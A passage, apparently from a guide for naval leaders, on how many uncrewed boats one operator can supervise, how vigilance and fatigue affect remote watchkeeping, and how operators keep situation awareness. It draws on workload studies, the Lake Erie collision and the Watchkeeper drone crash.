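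Switching between vessels also takes time, because the operator has to recall where the next one is and what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell counted this as part of the interaction time because they could not measure it separately. Their software recorded mouse clicks but not when a person understood the situation. Anyone timing interventions on real boats should also include the switching time, and so start timing when the operator turns their attention to the vessel rather than at the first command.

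### Is 70% the limit?

Planners often treat 70% utilisation as the point beyond which performance drops. By that rule, one operator could supervise four of the patrol boats but not five.

Lee and colleagues trace the figure to Schmidt, who in 1978 modelled air traffic controllers as a queue and found that the average delay rose rapidly as the share of time they were busy went from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and a colleague found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 2010 study by Cummings and others found the same effect in people using planning software to control several uncrewed vehicles. It is encouraging that the results agree across different tasks, but Cummings led two of the three studies, and none involved boats.

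In their own experiment, Lee and colleagues asked 28 students to set the speeds of simulated aircraft so that none came too close together. The students worked in bursts separated by breaks of up to 30 seconds. Errors rose linearly with utilisation, with no sudden jump. The fitted error rate was about 28% when students were busy a third of the time, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. The effects did not build up from one burst to the next.

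This does not refute the 70% rule. The students had no experience of the job and worked for less than 20 minutes at a time. Lee and colleagues restarted the utilisation calculation at the start of each break, so a person recorded as a third busy had only just gone back to work. They also measured mistakes, whereas Schmidt measured delays.

Delays can rise steeply as an operator gets busier, even if the operator works just as well as before. In a standard queueing model, where calls arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait equals the average handling time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy. If interventions take three minutes on average, the average wait is 4.5 minutes at 60% utilisation, 9 minutes at 75% and 27 minutes at 90%. The model exaggerates the wait for a handful of boats, because a boat that is already waiting does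 not call again, but waits still grow as utilisation rises.

A 70% ceiling is reasonable for planning because waits are already becoming long at that level and a small increase in traffic makes them much longer, though 70% is not a sharp threshold. The ceiling has to cover everything the operator does. Four patrol boats take 60% of the operator's time, and six minutes an hour of radio calls and log-keeping bring the total to 70%.

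### When two vessels call at once

An operator with a low average workload can still be overloaded at times. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn tasks with occasional human help, estimates that one person supervising ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. But it warns that these averages put no limit on how many alerts could occur at once or how long a robot might wait for help.

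The table shows how the risk grows for the patrol boats, assuming that each needs attention 15% of the time, independently of the others, and that every intervention takes three minutes.

| Boats | Share of the operator's time | Chance that another boat also needs attention when one calls | Wait for the last boat if all call together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 45% | 28% | 6 minutes |
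| 4 | 60% | 39% | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 75% | 48% | 12 minutes |
| 6 | 90% | 56% | 15 minutes |

An operator supervising four boats is well within the 70% rule, but more than a third of calls come when another boat also needs attention. The second boat may then wait up to three minutes. In that time it would travel about 460 metres at a patrol speed of five knots, and more than three kilometres at 35 knots.

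The true risk is probably higher, because calls from boats in the same waters are not independent. A single fog bank, fishing fleet or jammer can affect them all within minutes. Spreading an operator's boats over different areas makes this less likely, but the operator then has to remember several local situations.

Waiting for an operator only delays a boat that can slow down or hold its position safely, but it may cause a collision if the boat is crossing a shipping lane. *Reverse to Advance* proposes staggering robots' work so that they need help at different times, and pausing only the robot that is waiting, though it did not test the idea with several robots. A leader can likewise arrange for boats to reach a harbour mouth or a refuelling point one after another. It also helps to decide beforehand which boat the operator will help first and who else can help the second.

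### Six ships for each operator

The best-known ratio in civilian shipping is one operator for every six ships. MUNIN, a European research project that studied uncrewed cargo ships from 2012 to 2015, assumed this ratio. According to *Remote Operation Centres for Autonomous Ships*, the operator would spend about ten minutes "virtually onboard" each ship, checking its progress, traffic, systems and weather, and so visit every ship about once an hour.

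Six ten-minute visits fill the whole hour. This 100% utilisation is less worrying than it would be if the operator spent every minute solving problems, because routine checks are easier to interrupt. But any alarm delays the next visit, and the operator has no spare time to catch up. Even when all goes well, each ship goes 50 minutes between visits, and a cargo ship at 15 knots covers more than 12 nautical miles in that time.

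The designers relied on a display to cover the gaps. It sorted 145 items of information about each ship into nine groups, each with a green, yellow or red flag (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015, *Final Report Shore Control Centre*). In two rounds of tests at a simulation centre in Germany, participants dealt with one event on one ship at a time, such as an engine fault or another vessel that failed to give way. In a third round in Sweden, added late in the project, they handled several alarms at once, usually on more than one ship, with radio calls as a distraction.

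MacKinnon and colleagues concluded that the tests were mostly successful and that they could not reject the hypothesis that one operator can monitor and control six ships. This is a cautious result, because a small test can fail to reject a hypothesis when it has little chance of exposing a problem. The tests of remote manoeuvring were not fully successful, and they wanted more research before anyone built a control centre for real use.

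People who quote the figure of six ships per operator tend to leave out its conditions. The ships would be uncrewed only on the deep-sea part of the voyage, with a team on board near the coast. Porathe, who worked on the project, recalls in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* that six was the maximum for "relaxed conditions", and operators would have taken fewer ships as traffic increased. For every 30 ships, MUNIN assumed five operators supported by a relief operator, a supervisor, an engineer and a captain, which makes nine people on duty, or one for every 3.3 ships.

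Actual operations have advanced more slowly than the proposal. Massterly, a Norwegian company that operates ships from shore, received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two vessels per operator that October, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. In 2026 it began a trial with three. All three vessels still had bridge teams aboard, and the man in the operations centre said that talking to them made the arrangement work, but a naval operator of uncrewed boats has no crew aboard to talk to.

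### From counting aircraft to dividing missions

The experiments most informative for a military leader used experienced military drone operators. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports four studies in an Israeli laboratory that imitated a drone control room. The first dealt only with health monitoring, which means checking that engines, communications and other systems work normally.

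Five operators began with five aircraft each. They checked 13 readings per aircraft against a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time, taking five minutes per aircraft. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. They found the work exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

Porat and colleagues then improved the display step by step. When software marked each reading as normal, doubtful or faulty and showed all the aircraft together, the time per aircraft fell to two minutes and operators spotted most faults in about five seconds. They could now supervise ten aircraft as effectively as five. After the researchers simplified the display further, to one map icon per aircraft, operators managed 15 to 17.

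The last change, adding graphs of each reading over time, reduced the number of aircraft an operator could supervise to ten, because operators spent more time investigating faults. With the graphs, they found the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95% of cases. The figure of "up to 15" therefore applies to operators who notice faults but do not have to diagnose them all, and who have no mission to carry out at the same time.

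Adding a mission sharply reduced the number one operator could supervise. In the second study, ten operators tracked a moving vehicle through a city. They kept the target locked 42% of the time with two linked aircraft, compared with 31% with one. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close one. But seven of the ten gave up before the end when they had to use three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious car and scan a shoreline.

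The third study compared single operators with teams that had one person per aircraft, all watching the same building. With two aircraft, one person missed hardly more vehicles than a pair did, and the pair filed more duplicate reports of the same vehicle (15% of reports against 5%). With three aircraft, a team of three missed about 1% of vehicles entering and leaving, while a single operator with extra software tools missed 3%. However, the team's duplicate reports rose to 25%, and it took 13 minutes to settle into the task instead of three and a half. With four aircraft, single operators felt lost, and some ignored one of the aircraft. Teams of four talked incessantly and still duplicated each other's reports.

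Porat and colleagues' fourth study is the most relevant to boats because its vehicle could hit obstacles. When one person drove a slow robot along a border fence and another watched for hazards, the pair missed 3% of obstacles and took three seconds to identify a hazard on the fence. One person doing both jobs missed 6% and took nine seconds. Yet one person who only watched the cameras of five robots did nearly as well as the pair. Switching between kinds of task was harder than watching more vehicles. Only three people did the single-operator tests, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

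These results led Porat and colleagues to ask how a group should share its missions, rather than how many systems one person can control. One operator does better than a team when the cameras cover the same area, because nobody has to coordinate, but a team does better when the areas are unrelated. A parallel study found that each aircraft beyond the fourth added very little to the area covered, which weakened the case for assigning more aircraft to each operator. Porat and colleagues recommended two aircraft per operator as the norm, three when necessary, and supervision of up to six if the areas are related.

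The same approach suits a group of boats. A leader with two operators and six boats could have one operator supervise the navigation of all six while the other works the sensors, instead of giving each operator three boats and every task that goes with them. Splitting the work this way would fail if supervising the navigation took more than one person's time, so the leader should calculate utilisation for each job as well as for each boat.

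### Crews for submarine-launched vehicles

An operator cannot watch underwater vehicles continuously, which changes how many one person can supervise. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, modelled how many crews a future attack submarine would need to operate a group of these vehicles. The number matters because each extra person aboard takes up a bed and scarce space, and can shorten a patrol by consuming food and oxygen.

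Landreth and Pfau considered three arrangements. With a person in the loop, as they assume for weapons, each crew handles one vehicle. With a person on the loop, for example during a coordinated search, a crew handles three. For fully autonomous work such as surveying the seabed, a crew handles 18. They assumed all three ratios as inputs to the model. They call the figure of three a first approximation and think the true number might be much larger.

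The results are still useful for showing whether crews or vehicles are the bottleneck. With four crews, each limited to one vehicle, the submarine could scan 240 miles a day whether it had three vehicles or eight, because nobody was available to operate the extra ones. When each crew could operate three vehicles, the total for eight vehicles rose to 659 miles a day. Raising the limit to 18 vehicles per crew did not increase that total, because the vehicles were now the limit, but it allowed two crews to do the work of four.

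Landreth and Pfau also report a "utilisation" of 0.69 for the best arrangements. The resemblance to the 70% rule is a coincidence, because their figure measures how much of the time the vehicles are working, not how busy the operators are.

### Uncrewed vessels still need people

Hatch and Miller (2007), in *Unmanned Vehicles Systems; Unmanned Vehicle Tactical Memorandum (TM 3-22-5-SW)*, a review for the US Navy, concluded that simply adding uncrewed vessels does not save manpower costs. Navies often hope these vessels will reduce the number of sailors they need, but the benefits Hatch and Miller found were longer time on station and fewer people in danger.

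One example is Spartan Scout, an experimental boat that the cruiser *Gettysburg* tested in 2003. It needed at least four people to operate: one to drive it from the ship, one to watch the sensors, one to steer it by radio during launch and recovery, and a coxswain who could take the helm when people were aboard. Launching and recovering both it and the ship's own inflatable boat took 18 sailors. The team also included an electronics technician and a mechanic.

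Spartan Scout was a prototype, and today's boats may need fewer people. A medium ship such as Seahawk does not need a deck crew to lower it into the water. But people still have to fuel, repair, arm and recover the vessels, and Landreth and Pfau point out that a navy needs enough people to operate some vehicles while others are under maintenance, even if the same sailors can do both jobs. Savings are possible when uncrewed vessels replace crewed ones, or when one operator can safely supervise several. A leader who has added boats without adding people should find out which existing duties the sailors have stopped doing.

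### Choosing a number for boats

No published ratio of operators to vehicles can be applied directly to naval boats. ASSURE found no field studies of people supervising several aircraft in missions like those planned for real operations. Most of the simulations did not model realistic flight, and their participants generally had no piloting experience. Coventry University recently found that one person can monitor about five self-driving road vehicles, but those vehicles can usually stop at the side of the road.

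The studies agree that operators can manage more vehicles when they only monitor them than when they also have a mission to run. They can manage fewer when the vehicles are in unrelated places, when they have to combine steering with searching, or when unexpected events are frequent. A sensible starting point for boats with a surveillance mission is therefore two per operator, with a third only if trials support it. More may be possible for vessels in good working order in open water that need little beyond a systems check. An operator who is steering a boat by remote control should not supervise any others.

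The leader can then use the unit's own exercises and logs, which should show how often each type of boat needs help and how long the operator takes, including the time needed to work out what is happening. The calculation should use the busiest hour the leader expects, because an average over a week of quiet patrols would hide it. If the patrol boat that needed three interventions an hour needs six near a port, each boat takes 30% of the operator's time, and two take 60%, which is close to the 70% ceiling.

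The leader should then ask how long a boat can safely wait for help. Suppose interventions take three minutes, but a boat in dense traffic needs one to start within a minute. An operator with two such boats cannot help both in time if they need help at once, even if utilisation is only 30%. The leader would have to slow the boats down, keep them out of the traffic, provide a second operator or assign one boat to each person. The span of control should be the lower of the number of boats that utilisation allows and the number that the longest safe wait allows.

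The number of vessels one operator can supervise will change during a watch, so the orders should specify who takes over a vessel when traffic gets heavier or the data link slows. Assigning fewer vessels is not always safer, because an operator with too little to do may stop paying attention.

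## Boredom, fatigue and the arrangement of watches

An operator can also have too little to do. Suppose one person supervises a slow survey craft that needs two minutes of attention an hour. Utilisation is about 3%, and an eight-hour watch contains 16 minutes of work. For the rest of the watch, the operator has to stay ready for something that will probably not happen, which people do badly even when well rested.

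### The vigilance decrement

People monitoring for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The classic experiments date from the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. Norman Mackworth built a similarly tedious test and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer jump one step a second around a blank clock face. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key.

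Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and the rate rose to 28% over the next hour. Most of the decline therefore came early, and cutting a watch from four hours to two would have done little to prevent it.

Mackworth found that participants who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed close to their starting level. A mid-session telephone call asking participants to do even better also restored their performance for a while, so they could evidently still see the double jumps.

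Part of the decline occurs because operators become less willing to report contacts. After an hour in which nearly every odd echo has turned out to be a wave, an operator may want more evidence before reporting a boat. This is sensible if false alarms have serious consequences, but it delays the response to a real contact.

### Depleted attention or under-stimulation

One explanation is that monitoring uses up attention faster than people can restore it. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) defend this view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. They point out that people rate the workload of monitoring tasks as high on NASA-TLX, although they hardly move. Blood flow in the brain also falls as detections fall, but stays steady in people who look at the same display with nothing to detect.

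The rival explanation is that the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders and responses become automatic. Ian Robertson and colleagues (1997) devised a test in which people press a key for every digit except 3. After a long run of other digits, they often press for the 3 as well. Critics reply that the test measures failure to hold back a habitual movement rather than failure to notice a faint signal.

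The two explanations imply different remedies. If attention is depleted, operators need rest and an extra task would make their performance worse, but if they are under-stimulated, an extra task should help. Ariga and Lleras (2011) found that two brief switches to another task prevented performance from declining during a long monitoring session, which supports the under-stimulation explanation. However, *Rest Is Best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared rest with several kinds of interruption and found that rest restored performance most.

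Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) propose a compromise in which the amount of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose control of it and more of it drifts to their own thoughts. This would explain why a telephone call helps and why the work still feels hard. None of the three accounts is generally accepted, so a leader should prefer arrangements that provide both variety and real breaks.

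### From the laboratory to a slow vessel

Mackworth's percentages should not be applied directly to a remote operation centre. A double jump lasts an instant, but a ship stays visible on radar for many minutes, so an inattentive operator is more likely to notice it late than to miss it. Real operators can also talk, stand up and change the display, and they know that a mistake could kill people.

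The real job is also harder because signals are rarer. Mackworth's participants had 24 an hour, while the operator of a survey craft may have one in a week. Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

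*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013) describes an experiment closer to the operator's job. Participants supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted almost half the time. The best performer mostly paid attention. The second best was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% lower, because he returned to the screen at regular intervals.

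This suggests that operators of a slow vessel can do well without watching it continuously, if they check it often enough. How often they need to check depends on how quickly trouble can develop. A glance every ten minutes may be enough for a glider in an empty ocean, but a speedboat at 20 knots covers more than three nautical miles in that time.

### How fatigue differs from boredom

A rested person can become bored within half an hour and recover as soon as something interesting happens. Fatigue takes longer to develop and to recover from. In *Summary Final Report for Unmanned Aircraft Systems in Air Carrier Operations*, written for the US aviation regulator, Nesthus, Fercho and colleagues (2021) define fatigue as reduced readiness for duty caused by sleep loss, the time of day and workload. According to Naval Technology, the US Congressional Research Service treats sleep deprivation and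 fatigue as distinct physiological states.

Boredom and fatigue need different remedies. A new task can rouse a bored operator, but it will only briefly mask the fatigue of one who has been awake all night. The two problems also make each other worse, since a sleepy person struggles to stay awake in a quiet, dim room with little to do.

Researchers have measured the effects of sleep loss more precisely than those of boredom. Lim and Dinges (2010) pooled 70 studies of people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Sleep loss had its largest effect on lapses in simple attention, about 0.8 standard deviations, and a small, statistically uncertain effect on the accuracy of reasoning. A tired operator may therefore answer questions sensibly at a briefing but fail to notice a contact an hour later.

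Nesthus and colleagues report that performance after 17 hours awake is comparable to performance at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%. According to US Navy policy, quoted in GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), effectiveness falls to 75% of normal or less after 18 hours awake. Alertness also drops between midnight and 6 a.m., whatever a person's schedule. An operator who gets up at 6 a.m. and takes over a vessel at midnight therefore starts the watch after 18 hours awake, just as this drop begins.

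The effects of short nights accumulate. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for two weeks. By the end, those limited to six hours or less performed as badly on some tests as people who had missed up to two nights of sleep, yet they were largely unaware of how much they had declined. Asking operators whether they feel fit is therefore a poor check, and leaders learn more by asking them when they woke up and how long they slept on each of the last few nights.

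### How much sailors sleep

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined fatigue in the surface fleet after collisions involving the destroyers USS *Fitzgerald* and USS *John S. McCain* killed 17 sailors in 2017. In 2020 it surveyed officers who had recently stood watch in charge of navigation, combat systems or engineering. Only 14% had slept the recommended seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and 67% had slept five hours or less. Navy policy recommended limiting the working day to 12 hours, but this limit was not kept for 88% of the officers.

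These estimates are based on 143 officers and have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. But a Navy survey in the same year, with over 10,000 responses, found a similar average of 5.4 hours of sleep. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) reports that sailors averaged 5.25 hours of sleep and had 6.26 hours a day available for it, both below the Navy's standard of 7.5 hours.

Good schedules had not solved the problem of fatigue. Nearly 90% of the officers in the 2020 survey were on fixed watches, which put work and sleep at the same times every day. The most common pattern was three hours on and nine off, which the Naval Postgraduate School's specialists recommend. A sailor might stand watch from midnight to three and again from noon to three. The nine hours between watches were meant to leave time for sleep, but maintenance, meetings and drills filled them. The Navy's survey found that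 sailors spent 69% of their waking time working.

Ships also had fewer enlisted sailors than they required, and the average shortfall grew from 8% in 2016 to 15% in 2020. Navy officials told GAO that small ships such as minehunters struggle most, because they have few people to share the watches. These ships are well suited to host uncrewed mine-hunting craft, but if the leader adds a remote operator's watch to the crew's existing duties, someone will probably sleep less.

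The Navy has tested rings and wristwatches that record sleep, and software that uses the data to schedule watches. Navy officials said both were promising but lacked money to expand. According to GAO, the Navy had put one office in charge of fatigue by January 2026 and expected to have a way to fund and introduce a solution by September 2027. Until then, most leaders who assign operators will have to rely on sleep diaries and direct questions. In the 2020 survey, 38% of officers reported having served under leaders who did not consider individual fatigue before routine work such as standing watch.

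### Remote pilots on shifts

Evidence from military drone crews suggests that being able to sleep in their own beds does not keep operators ashore rested. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2024) found that many service members in jobs prone to fatigue, including remote pilots and officers on watch floors, slept less than seven hours a night. Of the 190 officers surveyed, about 67% slept six to seven hours and 26% less than six, according to Fox 41 Yakima. An Army remote pilot told the auditors that "you are generally sleep deprived always". The surveyed officers still slept longer than those in the survey of ships, though the two groups had different jobs.

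In their review, Nesthus and colleagues describe a 2008 study of drone crews by Tvaryanas and others, which found that fatigue was worse on day and night shifts than on evening shifts, and worse when crews changed shifts rapidly than when they changed slowly. The researchers blamed poor scheduling and too little time for recovery sleep. Other studies in the review found that some crews were already tired when they arrived at work, so controlling duty hours alone addresses only part of the risk.

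*Literature Review and Annotated Bibliography* (Durham, Mofle and colleagues, 2020), the source material for that review, points out that remote pilots have the advantage of not crossing time zones on the way to a mission. However, they often sit for long periods in dark rooms, which makes it harder to stay awake after a bad night's sleep.

The link between fatigue and accidents is less certain. Durham and colleagues cite an analysis of 56 US Army drone accidents between 1995 and 2003, which attributed about 20% to human error and listed fatigue as a contributor to errors of judgement. The analysis therefore links fatigue to about 11 accidents at most, and investigators seldom have a record of how long the operator had slept.

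### The Lake Erie collision

A collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024 shows how a watch can fail without any sign that the person on duty was tired. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a civilian agency, was collecting water samples about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan, with the SeaTrac SP-48, an uncrewed, surfboard-shaped craft nearly 16 feet long. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that a pilot was supervising it from home with the craft's navigation cameras and video recording switched off.

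The craft was in "adapted hold" mode, in which it returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. It could not judge or avoid nearby traffic. At about 7.12 p.m. a 45-foot pleasure boat ran over it at around 20 knots. The impact threw the boat's driver to the deck, causing minor injuries, and the wreckage jammed one of the propellers. The research craft, worth about $186,000, was beyond repair, and the boat needed about $100,000 of repairs.

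The boat's driver had six decades of boating experience but never saw the uncrewed vessel, which had no horn and showed only about a foot of hull above the water in three-foot waves. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that the boat's radar mast was folded down and that the driver was not monitoring the radio or a chart display. The boat also lacked AIS, the system vessels use to broadcast their identity and position. None of this broke the rules for a boat of that size.

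In findings published on 27 October 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that the craft was too hard to see, hear or detect electronically for an area that pleasure boats used regularly. Press accounts differ on whether AIS would have helped. The Maritime Executive says it would have revealed the craft's position, while *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) says the AIS equipment that local pleasure boats usually carry was unlikely to detect the craft.

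The board also found the pilot's passive monitoring insufficient for those waters. Combined with the craft's poor visibility, it effectively left the vessel without a proper lookout. The automation held position well, and that task seems to need no watching, but the pilot was the only possible lookout. With the cameras off and no AIS signal from the boat, even an alert pilot, on a shorter watch or after a better night's sleep, would have had little chance of noticing the approach.

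Switching on the cameras might not have been enough either. At 20 knots the boat covered its last two nautical miles in six minutes, so the pilot would have needed to check the picture every few minutes or have software that raised an alarm. The pilot would then have needed a way to respond, such as a horn, a bright light or enough speed to move clear.

The board made six recommendations:

- The Coast Guard should set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, covering visibility and collision avoidance, and write them into federal regulations (two recommendations).
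- NOAA should require its craft to be visible enough to other boaters, test whether they are, and match remote monitoring to each craft's real autonomy, mode and location (three recommendations).
- SeaTrac should make the SP-48 easier to see, as far as practicable.

The Coast Guard drafted best-practice guidance in 2020 and began work on a separate instruction in 2021, but had issued neither by the time the board reported. The recommendation on monitoring is the most useful one for a leader assigning operators. "Hold position" describes what the vessel does, and the orders should also specify who keeps a lookout, with which sensors, and how often.

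### Arranging the watch

The number of people needed to staff one desk day and night depends mainly on how many hours each person watches per day, rather than on the length of each watch. The table includes a 15-minute overlap at each handover but no allowance for leave, sickness or training.

| Pattern | Hours on watch per person per day | People | Handovers a day | Total overlap a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
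| 8 hours on, 16 off | 8 | 3 | 3 | 45 minutes |
| 4 hours on, 8 off | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 hours |
| 6 hours on, 18 off | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 hour |
| 3 hours on, 9 off | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 hours |

Shorter watches need few extra people, but they break up the time off. Three hours on and nine off leaves at most nine hours at a time for sleep, meals, washing and any other duties. This may suit operators aboard a ship, whose bunks are a minute away. For operators who drive to a centre ashore, six hours on and 18 off requires the same number of people and leaves a whole night free. Both patterns repeat every 24 hours, so the body can adapt. Five hours on and ten off repeats every 15 hours, so the time of day at which a person sleeps keeps changing.

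Even three hours is long by Mackworth's standard. Two operators can avoid such long spells of watching by swapping jobs every half hour. For example, one could watch the vessel while the other interprets sensor data or writes reports. Mackworth's participants rested between spells, so the experiment does not prove that switching to other work would help as much. This arrangement requires a second qualified person at all hours, which means eight people instead of four if each works six hours a day. If the second job has to be done anyway, the only extra requirement is training each person to do both.

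The drone studies favour slow rotation between day and night shifts over fast rotation, while the Navy's policy favours fixed watches. Fixed watches need no extra people, but whoever has the night watch works through the overnight low in alertness every time. A leader can compensate by giving that watch fewer vessels and by scheduling launches, recoveries and harbour approaches for daytime where the mission allows.

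Handovers are risky because the new operator starts without knowing what happened on the previous watch. The best evidence on improving them comes from hospitals. Starmer and colleagues (2014) taught doctors in nine hospitals to hand over patients in a standard order, ending with the incoming doctor repeating back the main points. Medical errors fell by 23%, and the handovers took no longer. The study compared the same hospitals before and after, so other changes may have contributed. A similar routine for operators would cover each vessel's position and orders, known faults, nearby traffic and what is likely to happen next. The outgoing operator should keep control until any close encounter is over.

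An overlap gives the incoming operator time to watch before taking control. If operators change over every three hours, this adds two hours of work a day, a third of one person's time on watch. Operators working in pairs can avoid much of this extra work by changing over at different times, so that someone who knows the situation is always at the desk.

Adding tasks to counter boredom needs no extra staff. In a driving simulator, Atchley and Chan (2011) found that drivers on a long, dull road steered better when they had a word task to do late in the drive. Durham and colleagues cite advice for drone pilots in search and rescue to alternate between missions with different mental demands. However, operators can become absorbed in the extra task, as some of Cummings and Mitchell's participants did with their schedules. The safest extra tasks keep attention on the vessel, such as predicting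 where the nearest ship will be in ten minutes and then checking the answer.

The last remedy is to relieve the operator of most of the watching. On the Bluebottle, the Australian surveillance craft that Devitt describes, alerts summarise long quiet periods so that the operator does not have to watch them. A useful summary might report that the vessel had met no traffic in three hours and was still on its track. It might also confirm that the radar and cameras were working throughout, since otherwise the operator could not tell whether the sea was empty or a sensor had failed.

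The evidence for such summaries is indirect. In Porat and colleagues' study, drone operators found faults far faster when software sorted the readings, but they were working at the time and had not just sat through hours of quiet. As with marked sonar images, operators also cannot catch what the software leaves out. Summaries could still reduce the number of people watching screens if someone stays close enough to answer an alert in time.

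## Situation awareness and taking over from the automation

An operator who answers an alert promptly still has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful. Psychologists call this understanding "situation awareness". The American engineer Mica Endsley introduced the idea in 1988 for pilots and later divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next.

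In a report on autonomous ships, the Dutch research organisation TNO (2019) repeats Endsley's distinction between situation awareness, a state of knowledge, and situation assessment, the process of reaching it. An officer on a bridge can build up awareness gradually over a watch, but a remote operator may have to complete the whole process quickly, several times a night, for different vessels.

### One crossing encounter

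Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat is heading north at 18 knots. Two nautical miles to the north-east, a fast supply boat is heading west at 24 knots towards an oil platform. At the level of perception, the operator sees the supply boat on radar and reads its course and speed.

At the level of understanding, the operator recognizes that the boats will collide if neither changes course or speed, because the supply boat's compass bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks. The operator also knows that the patrol boat must give way, because the international collision regulations require a vessel under power to keep clear of another crossing from its right. At the level of foresight, the operator expects the boats to meet in four minutes and sees that turning right would take the patrol boat behind the supply boat.

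Awareness can fail at any of these levels. An operator may miss the radar echo, or may read both speeds correctly without noticing the steady bearing. Foresight is the hardest level because it depends on what someone else intends to do. TNO's breakdown of collision avoidance lists three ways to find this out: communicate with the other vessel, check its behaviour, or use existing knowledge. An operator who knows that supply boats slow down near the platform will expect this one to cross later than it would at its present speed. The operator needs this prediction before working out how much room there is, choosing a manoeuvre and making it obvious to the other vessel.

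The operator also needs to know what the patrol boat's own automation is doing. If the software has already begun a turn to the right, an operator who is unaware of it may order a manoeuvre that cancels the turn.

### What distance takes away

*What factors may influence decision-making* (Lynch, Banks and colleagues, 2022) describes what mariners call "ship sense" as knowledge that navigators gain through their senses, such as from the feel of the ship's movement and the view outside. As well as the vibrations and engine sounds that Albrecht and colleagues mention, an officer on board can sense from the motion that the waves have grown, and may smell burning before any alarm sounds. The officer can also see the whole horizon by turning their head, whereas a screen shows only what the cameras cover.

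A single camera also removes the sense of depth that comes from having two eyes. The loss matters when an operator is bringing a boat alongside a pier or approaching a person in the water, but it makes little difference at two miles, where even a sailor on deck judges distance by size and by the horizon.

Instruments can replace some of the physical sensations that remote operators lose. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton (Lynch, 2025), one operator said that the control centre displayed the vessel's heel and roll as angles. But the operator has to look at the angle, whereas a sailor on board feels the roll while doing something else. Remote operators also cannot check a reading against their own senses, a difficulty that Lynch and colleagues point out in the MUNIN tests of a shore control centre.

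Some designers try to restore the feeling of being aboard. In Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design*, Ole Andreas Alsos of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) describes the aim as "creating presence". His laboratory built a workstation for this purpose. It gives priority to the camera view and shows clearly whether the person or the automation has control, according to *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025).

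In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues cite work by Osga and McWilliams in which adding pictures and sound to a display for uncrewed vessels improved collision avoidance and responses to alarms. But distracted operators using early versions of the display were at high risk of misunderstanding what the automation was doing, and the rear camera drew attention away from other visual tasks. A vivid picture can therefore increase operators' confidence without improving their understanding of the situation.

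### Out of the loop

People who stop making decisions gradually lose track of both the situation and the machine, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Lynch and colleagues report that Endsley and Kiris found that automating the thinking part of a task particularly harms the second level of awareness, comprehension. People can still read the displays, but they understand less of what the readings mean and have more trouble diagnosing faults.

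Automation can also improve awareness by reducing workload, as Endsley and Kaber found. The effect depends largely on which function is automated. Automatic course-keeping on a patrol boat frees the operator to follow the traffic, but the operator loses the main reason to follow it if the system also assesses the traffic.

Frizell and Weir warn that people are least ready to take over when automation fails. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found in their review of autonomous ships that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

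### The Watchkeeper accident

Watchkeeper is a British military surveillance drone. On 13 June 2018, one crashed at West Wales Airport during pilot training, after its crew misunderstood what the automation was doing. Lynch and colleagues analysed the official accident report using the Perceptual Cycle Model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976. In this model, information from the world activates an expectation based on past experience (a schema). The expectation guides what people do and where they look, which brings in new information, and the cycle repeats. A wrong expectation can persist because it directs attention to evidence that fits it.

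The drone touched down in a crosswind, but its automatic landing system did not register the contact. The system aborted the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The drone had drifted off the runway, and the crew saw grass on the video. Air traffic control had just reported a touchdown, and drones had drifted at this airport before, so this one seemed to be on the ground. The crew knew from earlier trials to cut the engine quickly on grass, and the pilot did so about six seconds after the automation had aborted the landing. The drone was 40 feet up, and it glided across a road into a tree.

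A display in front of the crew showed the aborted landing, the altitude and the rate of climb, but the alert was small and silent. The video was more compelling, though much poorer evidence. The camera was meant for reconnaissance rather than landing, and the crew had followed standard procedure by turning it backwards to protect the lens.

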